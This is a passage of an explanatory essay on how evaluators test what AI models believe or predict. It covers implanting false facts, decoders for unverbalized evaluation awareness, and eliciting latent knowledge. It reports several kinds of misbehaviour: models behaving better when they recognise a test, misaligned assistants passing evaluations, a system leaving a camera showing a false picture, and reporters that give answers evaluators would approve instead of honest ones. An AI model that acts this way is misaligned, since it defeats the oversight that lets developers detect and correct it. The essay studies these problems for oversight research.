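The processes in these studies are much simpler than ordinary text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a more realistic test. Researchers hid a variable with eight possible states in text and trained a model on it. The model tracked a noisy version of the ideal belief state, but the decoder's R² was only about 0.08 higher than for a control model, which had seen the eight states just as often without learning how each one constrains the next. Most of the decoder's success came from recognising the current state, not from expectations about how it would change.

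### Language models taught a false fact

A false fact provides a different kind of known case. Belief in a fact leads to predictions, though it is not itself a prediction of an event. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should expect a cake baked at 350°F to be raw in the middle. Someone relying on ordinary knowledge would not expect that, so the evaluator can tell which belief the model is using.

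Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false facts, mostly in the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible news items, while others contradicted basic science, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They used three methods: a persuasive prompt, a direct edit of the model's weights, and training on 40,000 invented documents written as if the fact were true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

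The researchers tested behaviour with tasks that depended on the implanted fact without mentioning it. For the cake example, the model had to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the model by telling it that its training had included something false, or by having another model argue against the fact for four turns. Finally, they trained a decoder on the model's activations for true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, then checked whether it classified the implanted fact as true and the real one as false.

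Weight editing worked poorly. Models trained on documents usually passed all the tests, except for the most implausible facts. Models given a persuasive prompt often abandoned the false fact under pressure, even though they had used it in their work and the decoder had usually classified it as true from their activations.

The researchers then set the decoder a harder test, using 20 false and 20 true facts implanted in a smaller model and 20 facts that it had not been taught. They trained each decoder to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out. The decoders detected most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

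The model may believe even a fact that the decoder exposes. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the decoder seems to have relied partly on how normal a statement sounded. The models also sometimes behaved inconsistently. One used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text. Although the researchers knew what they had taught the model, they did not know exactly what it had learned. Smith and colleagues make the same objection to using specially trained models as known cases.

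Training a new model for every false fact takes a lot of compute. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) instead trained a single model to accept any fact placed between special tags in its prompt. A response counted as showing belief if it acted on the fact and never mentioned the tags as its source. On simple questions about facts absent from training, the original model showed belief in 9% of responses. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

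Some of the models had further training that rewarded them for using the fact without citing its source. This raised their scores on several tests but made the scores less trustworthy, because the reward was almost the same as the measure of belief. The researchers therefore also used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from a middle layer into the words they would tend to produce. When the original model repeated a false fact, words such as "false" and "incorrect" often appeared in the translation. In the models with further training, these words were about as rare as they were for true facts. The lens is a better check because the reward did not use it, although a model can believe that something is false without such words appearing.

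### When behaviour and activations disagree

Suppose an evaluator tests whether the robot expected a shut door by watching its route and by decoding its activations. There are four possible combinations:

| Route suggests a prediction | Decoder reports a prediction | Likeliest explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The robot predicted a shut door and acted on it, or the same shortcut misled both methods |
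| Yes | No | The robot followed a habit or fixed rule, or it stored the prediction where the decoder could not read it |
| No | Yes | The robot did not use its prediction, something else outweighed it, or the decoder worked out the answer itself |
| No | No | The robot made no prediction, or the situation gave it no reason to act and the decoder read the wrong layer |

The forgotten chess puzzles, in which Leela found the winning move and then played another, belong in the third row. A model playing a historical character may belong in the second. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that adopting a persona only partly changed models' internal representations of truth, so what they said in character could differ from what their activations indicated.

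Two positive results are strong evidence only if the methods make different mistakes. Suppose the situational test has the same error rates as the decoder, so each positive result multiplies the odds that the system made a prediction by 0.9/0.15, or 6. If their errors are independent, two positive results multiply the odds by 36, which raises a prior probability of 20% to 90%.

Now suppose the robot takes the courtyard after 17:50 out of habit, and the decoder reads the time of day from the activations. The time of day then causes both positive results. If the two methods always err together, the second positive adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 60%.

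Evaluators can check whether the two methods' errors are independent by running both on the same known cases. If each method reports a nonexistent prediction in 15% of the runs without one, and the errors are independent, both should do so in 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2%, of those runs. If both instead do so in 12% of those runs, and both find the prediction in 81% of the runs with one, two positive results favour a prediction by only 0.81/0.12, or 6.75 to 1. Given a starting probability of 20%, two positive results then raise the probability of a prediction to about 63%.

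Slocum and colleagues' prompted models may be a real example of this problem. The prompt contained the false fact, which could affect both the model's work and the activations that the decoder read. Pressuring the model helped because it changed how the model should treat the prompt. Likewise, the evaluator could test the robot in the evening instead, when it has just learned that the caretaker will shut the door early.

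### Whether a model expects to be tested

Developers already need to detect when a language model expects its answer to be scored, because a model that recognises an evaluation may behave better as a result. They usually look for statements such as "this is probably a test" in the model's written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without writing this down.

The UK AI Security Institute found signs of this in two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic published the results in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, report the figures:

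| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified the evaluation when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

The spontaneous remarks alone would suggest that the newer model recognised fewer tests. But the higher rate comes from answers the model gave when asked, which are weak evidence of what it had recognised beforehand.

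*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear decoders could distinguish evaluations from ordinary use in every model tested, with an AUC above 0.7. The AUC is the chance that a decoder ranks a randomly chosen evaluation above a randomly chosen ordinary conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. The labels record only where each prompt came from, so a decoder could score well even if the model did not recognise the evaluations as tests.

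To create a system whose predictions are known, Donnelly and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents. The documents describe a family of models that add the symbol "§" to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training discouraged the model from discussing the symbol or the evaluation in its reasoning. The symbol was meant to show, for each answer, whether the model believed it was being evaluated.

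The model's use of the symbol changed with that expectation. The model normally added it to 5% of its answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The share rose to 94% when the prompt said the model was being evaluated, and fell to zero when the prompt said it was not. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the model used the symbol in nearly every answer unless the prompt said this was not an evaluation.

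The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before the model wrote it. They used linear decoders, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They built all three from the original model, so none could have learned what the symbol meant. These are the AUCs for the best version of each:

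| Method | Median of four datasets | Ordinary conversations | Prompts designed to look like tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear decoder | 0.661 | 0.794 | 0.527 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.717 | 0.821 | 0.516 |
| Activation oracle | 0.632 | 0.562 | 0.517 |

None of the three methods was reliable, and all were close to guessing on the prompts designed to look like tests. Some apparent successes also had a simpler explanation. In one dataset, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. One decoder scored 0.931 on that dataset, but its median across the four datasets was only 0.485.

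That decoder's direction was the most effective for steering. Adding it to the activations raised the rate of the symbol on HarmBench from 5% to 41%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.2%. A direction can therefore change an expectation without being a good way to read it.

The label may account for some of the failures. The symbol mostly followed cues typical of exam questions, rather than suspicions about why someone was making a request. In one set of tasks involving software tools, it appeared in only 0.4% of answers even when the model was told it was being evaluated. The model may still not have expected an evaluation, or it may not have learned to use the symbol in such tasks. If it did expect one, a decoder that correctly detected this would have received a lower score.

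#### Why recognising a test weakens the evidence

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an evaluation depends on the system not recognising that it is being tested. In the paper's example, a company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant that has a 50% chance of being misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developers did not intend. A misaligned assistant would write insecure code in 1% of tasks. If it does not recognise the tests, its chance of passing them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so a perfect record reduces the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000.

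If a misaligned assistant can recognise every test and behaves well in all of them, it is certain to pass, so a perfect record leaves the probability of misalignment at 50%. If one misaligned assistant in ten can recognise the tests, a perfect record still lowers the probability only to about 9%.

Situational tests of predictions have the same weakness. A robot that recognises a staged corner may wait because it expects the evaluators to want it to, not because it expects somebody to come round the corner. More trials at staged corners would not show which prediction made it wait. The evaluator could instead vary how much the corner looks like a test separately from the chance of meeting somebody, or use recordings of the robot's ordinary work.

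It is unclear how often this affects current models. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which changing models' awareness of being tested changed their behaviour. They also cite one in which adding or removing written remarks about being tested had little effect on the models' answers.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The evaluator can check the answer in all these cases, but some predictions are about events that the evaluator can't observe even afterwards. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions. One series might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. To predict that picture, the system must in some sense know about the tampering, but people who see only the picture would think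 the diamond was safe.

Suppose they train a "reporter", which works much like a decoder, to answer questions from the system's internal state. They can label only the cases that they understand themselves. The reporter may learn to translate what the system expects, which Christiano and colleagues call direct translation. Or it may learn to work out what a person would believe after seeing the video, which makes it a "human simulator". The hospital's fire door gives a simple comparison:

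| Camera | System expects the door to be | Picture will show the door | Direct translator answers | Human simulator answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Shut | Shut | Shut | Shut |
| Working | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Stuck on an old picture | Open | Shut | Open | Shut |

If the training examples come only from working cameras, both reporters get every answer right, so we can't tell them apart by their accuracy. If people sometimes mislabel the examples, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

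Evaluators can respond by adding cases in which they have tampered with the camera themselves and know the true answer. These cases rule out a reporter that always answers according to the picture, but not one that simulates a person who knows about those particular tricks. A more capable system might also find other ways to tamper with the camera.

Direct translation may also be easier to learn, since the system has already worked out what is happening. Christiano and colleagues thought this plausible and considered ways to favour direct translation during training, but found possible situations in which each would fail. They required a method that would work in the worst case, so their counterexamples do not show that simple methods usually fail.

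Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved a more general result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. If the evaluators who give feedback make mistakes that the system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will learn to give the answers the evaluators would approve, not honest ones. Even with perfect feedback, training may still produce a system that simulates the evaluators. This can happen if the evaluators would make mistakes in some situation outside training and the training method does not favor one system over another that performs equally well.

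The theorem shows only that this may happen, not that it will or how often. It applies only to training that depends on the system's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest providing feedback with tools that read a system's internals, but they do not offer a solution. Such tools would have to avoid the same problem, because a decoder trained on human labels can also learn to simulate the people who supplied them.

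*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites work from 2022 that found, without using human labels, directions in activations that separate truth from falsehood. But a direction found this way may represent something else that usually accompanies truth, as when Slocum and colleagues' decoder responded to how normal a statement sounded.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes telling the model during training how good the oversight is, across a range from weak to strong, and then asking it in use to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The model never receives feedback from an ideal evaluator, so it has to extrapolate. Its answers might reflect the information it has, or they might imitate those of a person somewhat better informed than the best evaluator it encountered.

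In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress within a year, or at least to learn why the problem was hard. Friedl and colleagues' theorem helps explain the difficulty, but no method yet guarantees honest answers about events that evaluators cannot check.
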